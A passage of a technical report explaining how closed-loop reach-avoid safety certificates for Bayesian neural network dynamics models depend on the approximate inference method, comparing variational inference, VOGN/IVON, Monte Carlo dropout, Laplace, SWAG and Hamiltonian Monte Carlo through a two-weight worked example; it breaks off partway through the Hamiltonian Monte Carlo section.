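# How closed-loop safety certificates depend on the approximate Bayesian inference method

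## What does a certified reach probability for a learned Bayesian model claim?

Control engineers choose the inputs to a physical system (the plant), such as a vehicle or a robot arm, so that it behaves the way they want. A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps the plant's current state to the next input. The plant and policy form a closed loop because each input changes the state from which the policy picks the next one. Engineers often lack accurate equations of motion for the plant, so they record how it responds to inputs, fit a model (commonly a neural network) to the recordings, and test the policy on the model.

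Such tests are weaker than what one would want before running a machine near people. Researchers in formal verification therefore try to prove statements about the closed loop, for instance that it reaches a goal region and avoids danger on the way with probability at least 0.9. This is still hard when neural networks are involved. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes sound guarantees under uncertainty as difficult, especially for closed loops, and its own tool starts from uncertainty with known bounds. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so it can represent how little a finite data set reveals about the plant. Verification tools can compute a guaranteed probability for a BNN too, but the meaning of that guarantee depends on the distribution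 over weights, which in practice is an approximation.

### A point mass and a model of it

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example in which a point mass moves on a plane towards a goal region, with an obstacle directly in its way. The state consists of two position and two velocity coordinates, and the policy applies two forces. In the simulator that serves as the plant, with the published constants, each step adds 0.35 times the velocity to the position, and the new velocity is 93% of the old velocity plus 0.07 times the force.

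The learner is given the positions of the goal and the obstacle, but not this law. Its only data are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The first transitions come from random states and actions. After that, the learner repeatedly runs its current policy on the plant, refits the model and improves the policy, so the later transitions come from the states those policies reached.

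In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) give the usual reasons for using a Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead of an ordinary network. Small biases in a learned model can badly distort the policy trained on it, and a model that is overconfident early in learning can lead to unsafe exploration. Gaussian processes tend to have better calibrated uncertainty but scale poorly to large data sets and many dimensions. BNNs aim to combine well-calibrated uncertainty with the ability to handle large, high-dimensional data sets.

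Write $w$ for the vector of all weights and biases in the network, and $f^w(x,u)$ for the next state that the network predicts from state $x$ and action $u$. The model of the closed loop is then

$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_{k-1} = \pi_{k-1}(x_{k-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate.

Before seeing data, the modeller chooses a prior $p(w)$, a distribution which expresses what weights are plausible. The data set $D$ consists of transitions $(x_i, u_i, x_i')$. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ measures how well a given weight vector accounts for them, and under the noise assumption above it is a product of Gaussian densities, one per transition, each centred on the network's prediction. Bayes' rule combines the two:

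$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}, \qquad p(D\mid w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_i' \mid f^w(x_i,u_i),\, \sigma^2 I\right).$$

This is the exact posterior, $p$ for short, and it is hard to compute. The network in the point-mass experiments has one hidden layer of 50 units, which with six inputs and four outputs makes 554 weights and biases. The denominator is therefore an integral of a nonlinear function over 554 dimensions, and it has no closed form. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods in that field, describes the computational problems of BNNs as worse than those of other Bayesian methods because modern networks have so many parameters. Some engineers apply Bayesian inference only to the output layer, which *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*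 (2026) calls promising. Others use an approximate posterior $q(w)$, obtained by a method such as variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

To predict the next state, one averages over the weights and adds the noise. With $q$ in the place of the exact posterior, the predictive distribution is

$$q(\bar{x}\mid x,u) = \int \mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar{x}\mid f^w(x,u),\,\sigma^2 I\right) q(w)\,dw.$$

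Its spread comes from the noise, which stays however much data the learner collects, and from epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with more data. The epistemic uncertainty is how much predictions vary across the networks that are plausible under $q$.

The model redraws its weights from $q$ at every time step, as Wicker and colleagues note, so a simulated trajectory uses a different network at each step. A real plant follows the same law throughout. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) represents this with one unknown parameter that determines the true dynamics and has a posterior.

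### The reach-avoid probability

Let $G$ be the goal region, $S$ the set of safe states outside the goal, and $N$ the time limit in steps. For the point mass, $S$ is the free space around the obstacle. A trajectory succeeds if it enters $G$ at some step up to $N$ and every earlier state lies in $S$. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x_0$ is

$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = \Pr\!\left[\exists k \le N:\; x_k \in G \;\text{ and }\; x_{k'} \in S \text{ for all } k' < k\right].$$

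A run fails if it hits the obstacle or doesn't reach the goal before time runs out. A typical specification sets a threshold on the reach-avoid probability and requires proof that the policy meets it from every permitted starting state. In this report, "certificate" means the proven lower bound on the model's reach-avoid probability under a given approximate posterior. *VeRecycle* (2025) and much of the control literature use the word for the mathematical object that serves as the proof.

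The probability has a recursive form which goes backwards in time. At the final step the value of a state is 1 if it lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. At any earlier step $k$, a goal state still has value 1, an unsafe state has value 0, and a safe state has the average value of wherever the model goes next:

$$V_k(x) = \int V_{k+1}(\bar{x})\; q(\bar{x}\mid x, \pi_k(x))\,d\bar{x} \qquad \text{for } x \in S.$$

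After $N$ rounds, $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability. The integral cannot be computed exactly, because the predictive distribution of a BNN has no closed form and the recursion uses it at every step for infinitely many states.

### From posterior mass to a lower bound

The method of Wicker and colleagues replaces the exact values with provable lower bounds. It grew out of a one-step version in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), where Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues studied the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in some region to a safe output. They showed that this probability equals the posterior mass, measured by $q$, of the set of weights that make the network safe on the whole region.

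The 2021 and 2023 papers apply this idea to the closed loop step by step. They divide the state space into cells, which in the point-mass task are 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.08 wide in each velocity coordinate. Each cell $c$ gets a number $K_k(c)$, which should never exceed the true value $V_k(x)$ of any state $x$ in the cell. Cells inside the goal get 1. For a safe cell, the simplest version of the algorithm computes $K_k(c)$ as follows.

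1. Choose a threshold $v$, usually the best value of $K_{k+1}$ among the neighbouring cells.
2. Find weights $w$ that send every state in the cell, under the policy's action and under any noise of ordinary size, to cells whose $K_{k+1}$ is at least $v$. Call the set of such weights $H$.
3. Set
$$K_k(c) = v \cdot \eta^n \cdot \int_H q(w)\,dw.$$

Here $n$ is the number of state dimensions and $\eta$ is the probability that one coordinate of the noise is of "ordinary size". The experiments use $\eta = 0.99$. The general version sums over several bands of probability instead of using a single threshold, but is otherwise essentially the same.

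Suppose that the neighbouring cells have $v = 0.8$ and that 90% of the posterior mass lies on weights that send the whole cell to them. With four state dimensions, $\eta^n$ is about 0.96, so the cell's value is $0.8 \times 0.96 \times 0.9 \approx 0.69$. The 0.9 comes directly from the posterior, and the 0.8 also depends on the posterior because it results from the same calculation one step later. The value at the start therefore includes a posterior factor for every step.

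Finding $H$ exactly is intractable, so the algorithm finds only part of it. It draws a weight vector from $q$, widens it into a small box, and uses interval arithmetic to pass the box of weights, the cell and the range of possible actions through the network. This gives a region guaranteed to contain every possible next state. If every cell in that region is good enough, the algorithm accepts the box; otherwise, it discards the box. Finally, it adds up the posterior mass of the accepted boxes, counting overlaps only once. For a Gaussian $q$ with independent weights, the mass of a box has an exact formula. Other forms of $q$ need Monte Carlo or numerical integration.

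The final number is a valid lower bound even though the search for boxes is a heuristic, because missing a good box can only lower the total. The central theorem of the 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues is that $K_k(c) \le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell. The computation is slow because the algorithm repeats the box search about $N m^n$ times, where $m$ is the number of cells along each of the $n$ dimensions. For the point mass and a horizon of 50 steps, it took roughly six hours on 90 logical processor cores.

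### What the authors say the number is good for

The derivation starts from a distribution $q$ over weights and proves a result about the process that $q$ defines. It does not require $q$ to be close to the exact posterior or any other distribution. The notation obscures this slightly because the papers write $p(w\mid D)$ throughout, even in the algorithm, where only an approximation is available.

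The papers qualify their bounds more carefully in the text than in the notation. Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their bounds are "valid only for a specifically trained BNN", because the predictive distribution depends on the inference method. The 2023 paper restates this in terms of a specific posterior, and the journal version, *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024), keeps the remark. Wicker and colleagues already expected different approximation methods to produce different safety profiles in their 2020 one-step work, but they did not test this in that work.

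In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues list approximate inference first among the limitations. They warn that if the posterior beliefs are flawed, for example because the inference is too approximate, the computed safety probabilities may not match the true ones. They soften the point by noting that, with more compute, inference for BNNs now scales to inputs with tens of thousands of dimensions. This addresses scale, but the paper does not estimate how far off a certificate can be when the posterior is poor.

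The word "true" is also used in two senses. In discussing how to improve a policy, both papers state that the "true reach-avoid probability" will be at least as high as the bound. That probability is $V_0$, the exact value for the BNN model under $q$. In the appendix on limitations, the true probability of safety is that of the real system. A reader who confuses the two will wrongly believe that the theorem covers the real system.

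### Three gaps between the certificate and the plant

It helps to write the difference out. Let $K$ be the certificate for some starting state, $P_q$ the exact reach-avoid probability of the model under the approximate posterior, $P_p$ the same quantity under the exact posterior, and $P_{\text{plant}}$ the probability that the real system succeeds under the same policy. Then

$$P_{\text{plant}} - K = (P_q - K) + (P_p - P_q) + (P_{\text{plant}} - P_p).$$

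We can call the three terms the verification gap, the inference gap and the model gap. The theorem guarantees that the verification gap is non-negative, but the method doesn't constrain the sign of the other two. $K$ is a lower bound for the plant exactly when the three gaps add up to zero or more, which the theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

The verification gap comes from the algorithm's simplifications. A weight vector counts only if it works for every state in the cell, interval arithmetic overestimates the range of the network's outputs, and a finite number of samples misses some boxes of weights that would count. The bound is also multiplied by a noise factor at every step, which lowers it substantially over long horizons. With four state dimensions and $\eta = 0.99$, a cell from which the model needs at least ten steps to reach the goal cannot get a certificate above about 0.67, however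 good the model and the policy are.

This gap is also the easiest to measure, since anyone can simulate the model and count successes. Wicker and colleagues did this in 2021 with 100 trajectories per estimate, starting from states fairly close to the goal. The columns on the right are for policies they had adjusted to raise the certified probability.

| Task | Simulated, original policy | Certified, original policy | Simulated, adjusted policy | Certified, adjusted policy |
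|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, no obstacle | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Planar car, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacle | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The certificate is 0.21 to 0.33 below the simulated rate with the original policies and 0.03 to 0.15 below it with the adjusted ones. The simulated rate of 0.738 has a standard error of about 0.04 because it comes from only 100 trajectories, so the smallest differences are weak evidence. The bound can also be completely uninformative. In an obstacle task from the same paper, the certificate was 0 for the area directly behind the obstacle, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely. All of these simulations ran on the learned model, so they contain no information about the other two gaps.

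The size of the verification gap depends on how much computation the verifier uses and how it searches the weight space. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues verified a model with three hidden layers and got an average certificate of 0.621. When they verified the same model again with more samples from the posterior, which took 1.5 times as long, the average rose to 0.867. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) addresses the one-step problem and improves the search by expanding boxes step by step, following the network's gradient. It reports bounds up to 40% tighter than the previous best on standard image benchmarks. Two certificates are therefore comparable only if the same verifier produced them with the same settings, and even then the verifier may be looser on one posterior than on the other.

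Tightening a certified lower bound can make it false for the plant, because the slack in a looser bound may happen to absorb an error in the posterior. If $P_q$ overstates the plant's reach probability by 0.1, a bound 0.3 below $P_q$ still holds for the plant, but a bound 0.03 below $P_q$ does not, even though it is the more accurate bound on $P_q$.

The inference gap is the one that the choice of approximation method controls. If $q$ puts more mass than $p$ on weights that send a cell to good neighbours, the probability under the model goes up and the certificate can go up with it, even though the data and the plant stay the same. If $q$ puts less mass there, both can go down. Measuring this gap directly would require the exact posterior, which nobody has. The nearest substitute is a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approaches the exact posterior as computation grows without bound.

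The model gap would remain even with perfect inference. One cause is misspecification, meaning that no weight setting describes the plant correctly under the assumed noise. Even in this example, no weight vector is exactly right, because the point mass obeys a linear law and the network is built from sigmoid curves, though the error may well be negligible. A plant whose noise grows with speed, or whose tyres wear down, would violate the assumptions more seriously.

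The other cause is finite data. Suppose a task has a single step, and the exact posterior gives 90% probability to plants on which the policy always succeeds and 10% to plants on which it always fails. The reach-avoid probability under $p$ is 0.9, which correctly summarizes what the data support. But the engineer has only one plant, and the policy's success rate on it is either 1 or 0. If it is 0, a certificate of 0.9 is still valid for the model, but it is useless to the engineer because the policy always fails on the real plant.

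Some Bayesian methods do make a claim about the true system. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) checks a candidate proof of safety on a separate set of posterior samples and concludes that, if the candidate passes, it also holds for the true, unknown system with high probability. This conclusion treats the true system as one more draw from the posterior, which is valid if the prior and model class are right (the model gap is negligible) and the sampler has converged (the inference gap is negligible).

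## How do the main inference methods approximate the posterior over weights?

Every approximation method avoids the integral in Bayes' rule by using only the product $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ or its gradient, which are easy to compute for any weight vector. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the exact posterior. Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG train a single network mostly as usual and build a distribution around it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior. The methods' results can differ by a factor of ten or more, even for a model with two weights.

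### A posterior with two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and Gaussian noise of known variance. The exact posterior is then Gaussian too. Suppose that each weight has posterior variance $s^2$ and that their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma = s^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19\,s^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

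Such a posterior arises when $x_1$ and $x_2$ mostly have opposite signs in the data, for example because the policy lowers one actuator whenever it raises the other. The data then determine $w_1 - w_2$ well but contain little information about $w_1 + w_2$.

Uncertainty about the weights gives the prediction at input $x$ a variance of $x^\top\Sigma x$. Noise adds the same variance at every input, so the comparisons below leave it out. The variance from the weights is $3.8\,s^2$ at $(1,1)$ and $0.2\,s^2$ at $(1,-1)$, so it should be 19 times larger at $(1,1)$, which is rare in the training data.

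### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference measures the distance between $q$ and the exact posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\,dw.$$

The divergence is zero only if $q$ matches the exact posterior. Because it averages over $q$, it heavily penalizes putting mass where the exact posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes missing regions where the exact posterior has mass.

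The formula still contains $p(w\mid D)$ and therefore the unknown integral $p(D)$, which statisticians call the evidence. But the evidence doesn't depend on $q$. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the rearrangement that makes the method practical:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound (ELBO)}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

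The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the exact posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. Its first term is higher when $q$ favours weights that fit the data, and its second penalises departures from the prior.

The mean-field version restricts $q$ to independent Gaussians, $q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j\mid\mu_j, d_j^2)$. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the standard way to train such a network. It stores a mean $\mu_j$ and a number $\rho_j$ for each weight, and computes the standard deviation as $d_j = \log(1+e^{\rho_j})$, which is always positive.

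1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\xi_j$ for every weight.
2. Set $w_j = \mu_j + d_j\,\xi_j$, which is a sample from $q$.
3. Compute $\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D\mid w)$, a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Differentiate this with respect to all $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$, and move both a little way downhill.

Step 2 writes the random weight as a smooth function of $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$, so step 4 can differentiate through it. Most of the computation goes into the gradient that ordinary training computes anyway. The method doubles the number of parameters, from 554 to 1,108 for the point-mass network in the previous section.

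For the two-weight posterior, no simulation is necessary. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, state the closed form of the KL divergence between two Gaussians. When the means agree and $q$ has variances $d_1^2$ and $d_2^2$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\frac{d_j^2}{0.19\,s^2} - \log d_j^2\right) + \text{constant}.$$

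Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_j^2 = 0.19\,s^2$, which is the variance of one weight when the other is known exactly. The predictions at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ then both have variance $0.19\,s^2 + 0.19\,s^2 = 0.38\,s^2$. This is a tenth of the correct variance at the unfamiliar input and almost twice the correct variance at the familiar one.

The optimiser has found the pair of independent Gaussians with the smallest divergence. That divergence is still about 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the engineer can't detect it from the training curve, which shows only the ELBO and not the evidence it should be compared with. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows the same effect in a linear regression with 12 features, where a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix recovered the exact posterior and a mean-field Gaussian could not.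 When Ober also tuned the prior's standard deviation by maximising the ELBO, the full-covariance version gave the correct value of 0.155, but the mean-field version gave 0.092, so the restriction on $q$ also distorted the prior.

A full covariance matrix would remove the problem in the example, but its number of entries grows with the square of the number of weights. The point-mass network would need 153,735 variances and covariances. Goan and Fookes describe a compromise by Barber and Bishop, who wrote the covariance as a diagonal matrix plus a few outer products of vectors. This form keeps the strongest correlations with fewer parameters.

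A second difficulty is that step 3 uses random samples, so its gradients are noisy. Wu and colleagues call variational inference in neural networks fragile because it depends on careful initialisation, tuning the prior variances and controlling this noise. They replaced the sampling with an approximate formula that carries means and covariances through the layers. The formula takes about as long to run as 300 samples, or as one sample if it ignores the covariances between units. Because of this fragility, two engineers who certify a system using "mean-field variational inference" on the same data may get different distributions.

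### VOGN and its successors

Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN) fits the same kind of distribution, a Gaussian with independent weights, but does so faster by using natural gradients, which account for how much a change in the parameters changes the distribution. *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) argues that natural-gradient methods are simpler to implement than the earlier gradient-based ones and need less memory and computation. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues then scaled VOGN to large image data sets in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019).

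At each step VOGN draws weights from the current $q$, computes the loss gradient $g_i$ separately for every example in a small batch of size $B$, and updates

$$h \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,\frac1B\sum_i g_i^2, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)}.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient, $N$ is the number of training examples (elsewhere $N$ is the time limit), $\delta$ is the prior precision divided by $N$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. All operations apply to each weight separately. The average squared gradient $h$ estimates the curvature of the loss, and weights with high curvature get a small variance. In the two-weight example, the result is again about $0.19\,s^2$ if the residuals are as large as the noise model assumes. If they are larger, the squared gradients overestimate the curvature, so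 VOGN returns a narrower distribution even though the model fits worse.

Squaring each example's gradient takes extra computation. Osawa and colleagues report 76 seconds per pass through the data for a ResNet-18 image classifier, compared with 44 seconds for Adam, the usual non-Bayesian optimiser.

Their recipe also has settings that change $q$ without changing the data. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the likelihood as though there were more data, and they raise it from a small value such as 0.1 to 1 during training. When they enlarge an image data set with cropped and mirrored copies, they multiply $N$ by 5 or 10, which shrinks the variances by about the same factor. They found that this improved performance. An engineer who uses such a setting in a control problem should record it with the certificate, because a tempered $q$ approximates a distribution other than the exact posterior.

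The current form of the method is Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), introduced by Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Instead of using per-example squares, IVON estimates the curvature by multiplying the batch gradient by the sampled weight's distance from its mean and dividing by the variance, all of which training has already computed. That estimate can be negative, so an extra term in the update keeps $h$ positive. Shen and colleagues trained language models with up to 773 million parameters from scratch using almost the same compute as Adam. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) likewise reports that IVON's running time is close to that of AdamW, a variant of Adam, and *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON with the same diagonal Gaussian.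 The old objection about compute therefore mostly no longer applies, but IVON still assumes that the weights are independent, so on the two-weight posterior it would also settle at $0.19\,s^2$ per weight.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique against overfitting. At every training step it sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, and engineers normally switch it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on during prediction and reading the variation between runs as model uncertainty. If $M$ is the trained weight matrix of a layer, the random matrix is

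$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability of keeping a unit. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) defines $q$ in the same way and points out that drawing a weight matrix from it is identical to running dropout on that layer.

To make a prediction, the engineer draws $T$ sets of masks $z$, runs the network once with each, and averages the outputs. The predictive variance is the sample variance of those outputs plus a noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani obtain the noise variance from the keep probability, the weight decay, the number of data points and a length-scale that describes the prior. The procedure needs no change to the trained network, which largely explains its popularity. The classifier in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification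 with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still uses essentially this procedure, computing the mean and variance of the predicted probability over random masks.

Gal and Ghahramani argue that this is Bayesian because dropout training with weight decay in effect minimises a KL divergence from $q$ to a posterior. In their derivation, the posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a related model built from layers of random functions. However, this $q$ is much more restrictive than a Gaussian, as the two-weight example shows.

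Let the trained weights be $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the keep probability 0.9. A random weight $w$ equals $m$ with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $0.9\,m$, the mean of its square is $0.9\,m^2$, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = 0.9\,m^2 - (0.9\,m)^2 = 0.09\,m^2.$$

The posterior variance $s^2$ doesn't appear in this result. The data affect the variance only through the trained value $m$, so a large weight gets a large variance even if the data determine it precisely. (Many software packages divide the kept units by 0.9 to preserve the average output. The variance is then $0.11\,m^2$, with the same dependence on $m$ alone.)

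The two weights multiply different inputs and have separate masks, so they are independent under $q$. The prediction therefore has variance $0.09\,(m_1^2+m_2^2)$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which is 0.18 when $m_1=m_2=1$. If $s=0.1$, the correct variances are 0.038 and 0.002, so dropout greatly overestimates the variance at both inputs. If $s=1$, the correct variances are 3.8 and 0.2, so dropout is about right at $(1,-1)$ but underestimates the variance by a factor of 21 at $(1,1)$.

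If the engineer collects a second data set just like the first, the exact posterior variances fall by about half with a weak prior, while the dropout variances stay the same. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a lemma that duplicating the data does not change the dropout distribution. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", but the problem is not limited to exact copies. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) finds that, in a simple network, the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the quantity being estimated, and not on the number of observations or their spread. An engineer can make the variances depend on the data by tuning the keep probability on held-out data, but only through one number for a whole layer or network.

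In the example, the distribution consists of four points: $(m_1,m_2)$ with probability 0.81, $(m_1,0)$ and $(0,m_2)$ with probability 0.09 each, and $(0,0)$ with probability 0.01. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that dropout always produces several separate peaks like this, even when the exact posterior has only one, and that biases get no uncertainty. With masks on its 6 inputs and 50 hidden units, the point-mass network would have $2^{56}$ possible weight vectors, and all others would have probability zero. Osawa and colleagues consider dropout unsuitable for continual learning for this reason. If the old posterior serves as the prior for new data, Bayes' rule cannot give probability to a weight vector that had none.

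### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and estimates how quickly the posterior falls off around its weights. Goan and Fookes trace its use in neural networks to Denker and LeCun, who proposed it as a practical form of inference, and to MacKay, who used it to compare models.

Training with a weight-decay penalty finds the most probable weights $\hat w$, the peak of the posterior. At the peak the gradient is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior has no linear term:

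$$\log p(w\mid D) \approx \log p(\hat w\mid D) - \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top A\,(w-\hat w), \qquad A = -\nabla^2 \log p(w\mid D)\,\big|_{w=\hat w}.$$

The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, so $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\hat w, A^{-1})$. The evidence doesn't depend on $w$, so it disappears on differentiation and isn't needed to compute the curvature matrix $A$. High curvature in a direction means the data determine the weights well there, and inverting $A$ gives a small variance in that direction.

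In the two-weight example, the log posterior is exactly quadratic, so $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ and the approximation equals the exact posterior, with variances of $3.8\,s^2$ and $0.2\,s^2$. The log posterior of a real network is not quadratic, and the method uses only the curvature at one point, so it will miss a second peak, a long tail or a curved ridge.

It also needs some modification before it works for networks of any size. Training rarely stops exactly at a peak, and then $A$ can have negative eigenvalues, which make no sense as inverse variances. The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton form

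$$A \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i J_i^\top J_i + \text{prior precision},$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights at the $i$th data point. This matrix never has negative eigenvalues. It still has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, which comes to 306,916 entries for the point-mass network and is hopeless for a network with millions of weights. Engineers therefore use one of several cheaper forms.

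- The diagonal form keeps only the diagonal of $A$ and inverts that. In the example each diagonal entry is $1/(0.19\,s^2)$, so the variances are $0.19\,s^2$ and the predictions are the same as in mean-field variational inference, with $0.38\,s^2$ at both inputs.
- The Kronecker form treats the layers as independent and writes each layer's block of $A$ as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For the point-mass network the small matrices have 5,166 entries altogether. In the example both weights sit in one layer with a single output, and the form is exact as long as one adds the prior precision without further approximation. It would lose the correlation if the weights sat in different layers.
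- The last-layer form fixes all earlier weights at their trained values and applies Laplace to the output layer, which leaves 204 uncertain weights in the point-mass network. If one fixes $w_1$ in the example and treats only $w_2$ as uncertain, the variance at both inputs is $0.19\,s^2$, half the mean-field value.

"We used a Laplace approximation" can thus mean an exact posterior or one that is 20 times too narrow at the input $(1,1)$, depending on the form of the approximation.

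Predictions involve another choice. One can draw weights from $q$ and run the actual network with them, as the other methods do, or replace the network by its linear expansion around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,\hat w) + J(x)\,(w-\hat w).$$

The predictive distribution is then a Gaussian with mean $f(x,\hat w)$ and covariance $J(x)A^{-1}J(x)^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so no sampling is necessary. Predicting with the linearised model makes sense because the Gauss-Newton matrix is that model's exact curvature, so the Gaussian over weights built from it applies to that model. Weights that fit the data well in the linearised model can fit it badly in the original network. In the two-weight example, the model is already linear, so linearising it does not change the predictions.

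The verifier of Wicker and colleagues passes boxes of weights through the original network $f^w$. If an engineer checks the uncertainty of a Laplace posterior with linearised predictions and then gives that posterior to such a verifier, the certificate will apply to a predictive distribution that the engineer has never checked. Linearising inside the verifier too would be consistent, and perhaps easier because the output is linear in the weights, but the certificate would then apply to the linearised model instead of $f^w$.

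### SWAG

Maddox and colleagues published SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) in 2019. It approximates the posterior by fitting a Gaussian to the weights that the optimiser visits around a good solution. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch. With a constant learning rate, the noise in these estimates keeps the weights moving around the solution.

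1. Train the network until it fits well, then continue with a constant and fairly high learning rate.
2. Save the weights at regular intervals, typically once per pass through the data, and keep running averages of each weight and its square. These give a mean and a diagonal covariance $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.
3. Keep the last $K$ deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix $R$.
4. Use the Gaussian with that mean and with covariance $\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}RR^\top$.

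The second term captures some of the correlations between weights without a full covariance matrix. Shen and colleagues group SWAG with Laplace and dropout as methods that minimise the ordinary loss during training rather than the variational objective, although all three have variational interpretations.

What SWAG returns in the two-weight example depends on how the optimiser jitters. Let $H$ be the curvature of the average loss, $B$ the batch size, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $C$ the covariance of the gradient noise. For a small learning rate the jitter settles into a distribution whose covariance $S$ satisfies

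$$HS + SH \approx \alpha\,C.$$

If the noise model is right and the prior is weak, the gradients of single examples have a covariance close to $H$, and averaging over a batch gives $C \approx H/B$. The solution is then $S \approx \frac{\alpha}{2B} I$. The jitter is equally large in all directions, so the correlation of 0.9 disappears and the prediction has variance $\alpha/B$ at both inputs. This variance depends on the learning rate and batch size, so more data will not shrink it unless the engineer also changes those settings.

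This calculation is idealised, because practical learning rates are not small and a finite run may be too short to spread out along the flattest directions. Even if the saved weights had exactly the posterior covariance $\Sigma$, the formula in step 4 would halve the correlation to 0.45, because half of the covariance comes from the diagonal term. The variance would be $2.9\,s^2$ instead of $3.8\,s^2$ at $(1,1)$, and $1.1\,s^2$ instead of $0.2\,s^2$ at $(1,-1)$.

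### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The methods so far all restrict $q$ to a form chosen in advance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) works without this restriction and returns samples of the weight vector, distributed according to the posterior.

It borrows from mechanics. Goan and Fookes describe the weight vector as the position of a particle, whose potential energy is low where the posterior is high:

$$U(w) = -\log\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big).$$

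The particle also has a momentum $r$, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy, most simply $\tfrac12 r^\top r$. The total energy is then $E(w,r) = U(w) + \tfrac12 r^\top r$. HMC repeats three steps.

1. Draw a new random momentum from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\epsilon$. Each consists of a half update of the momentum, a full update of the position and another half update of the momentum:
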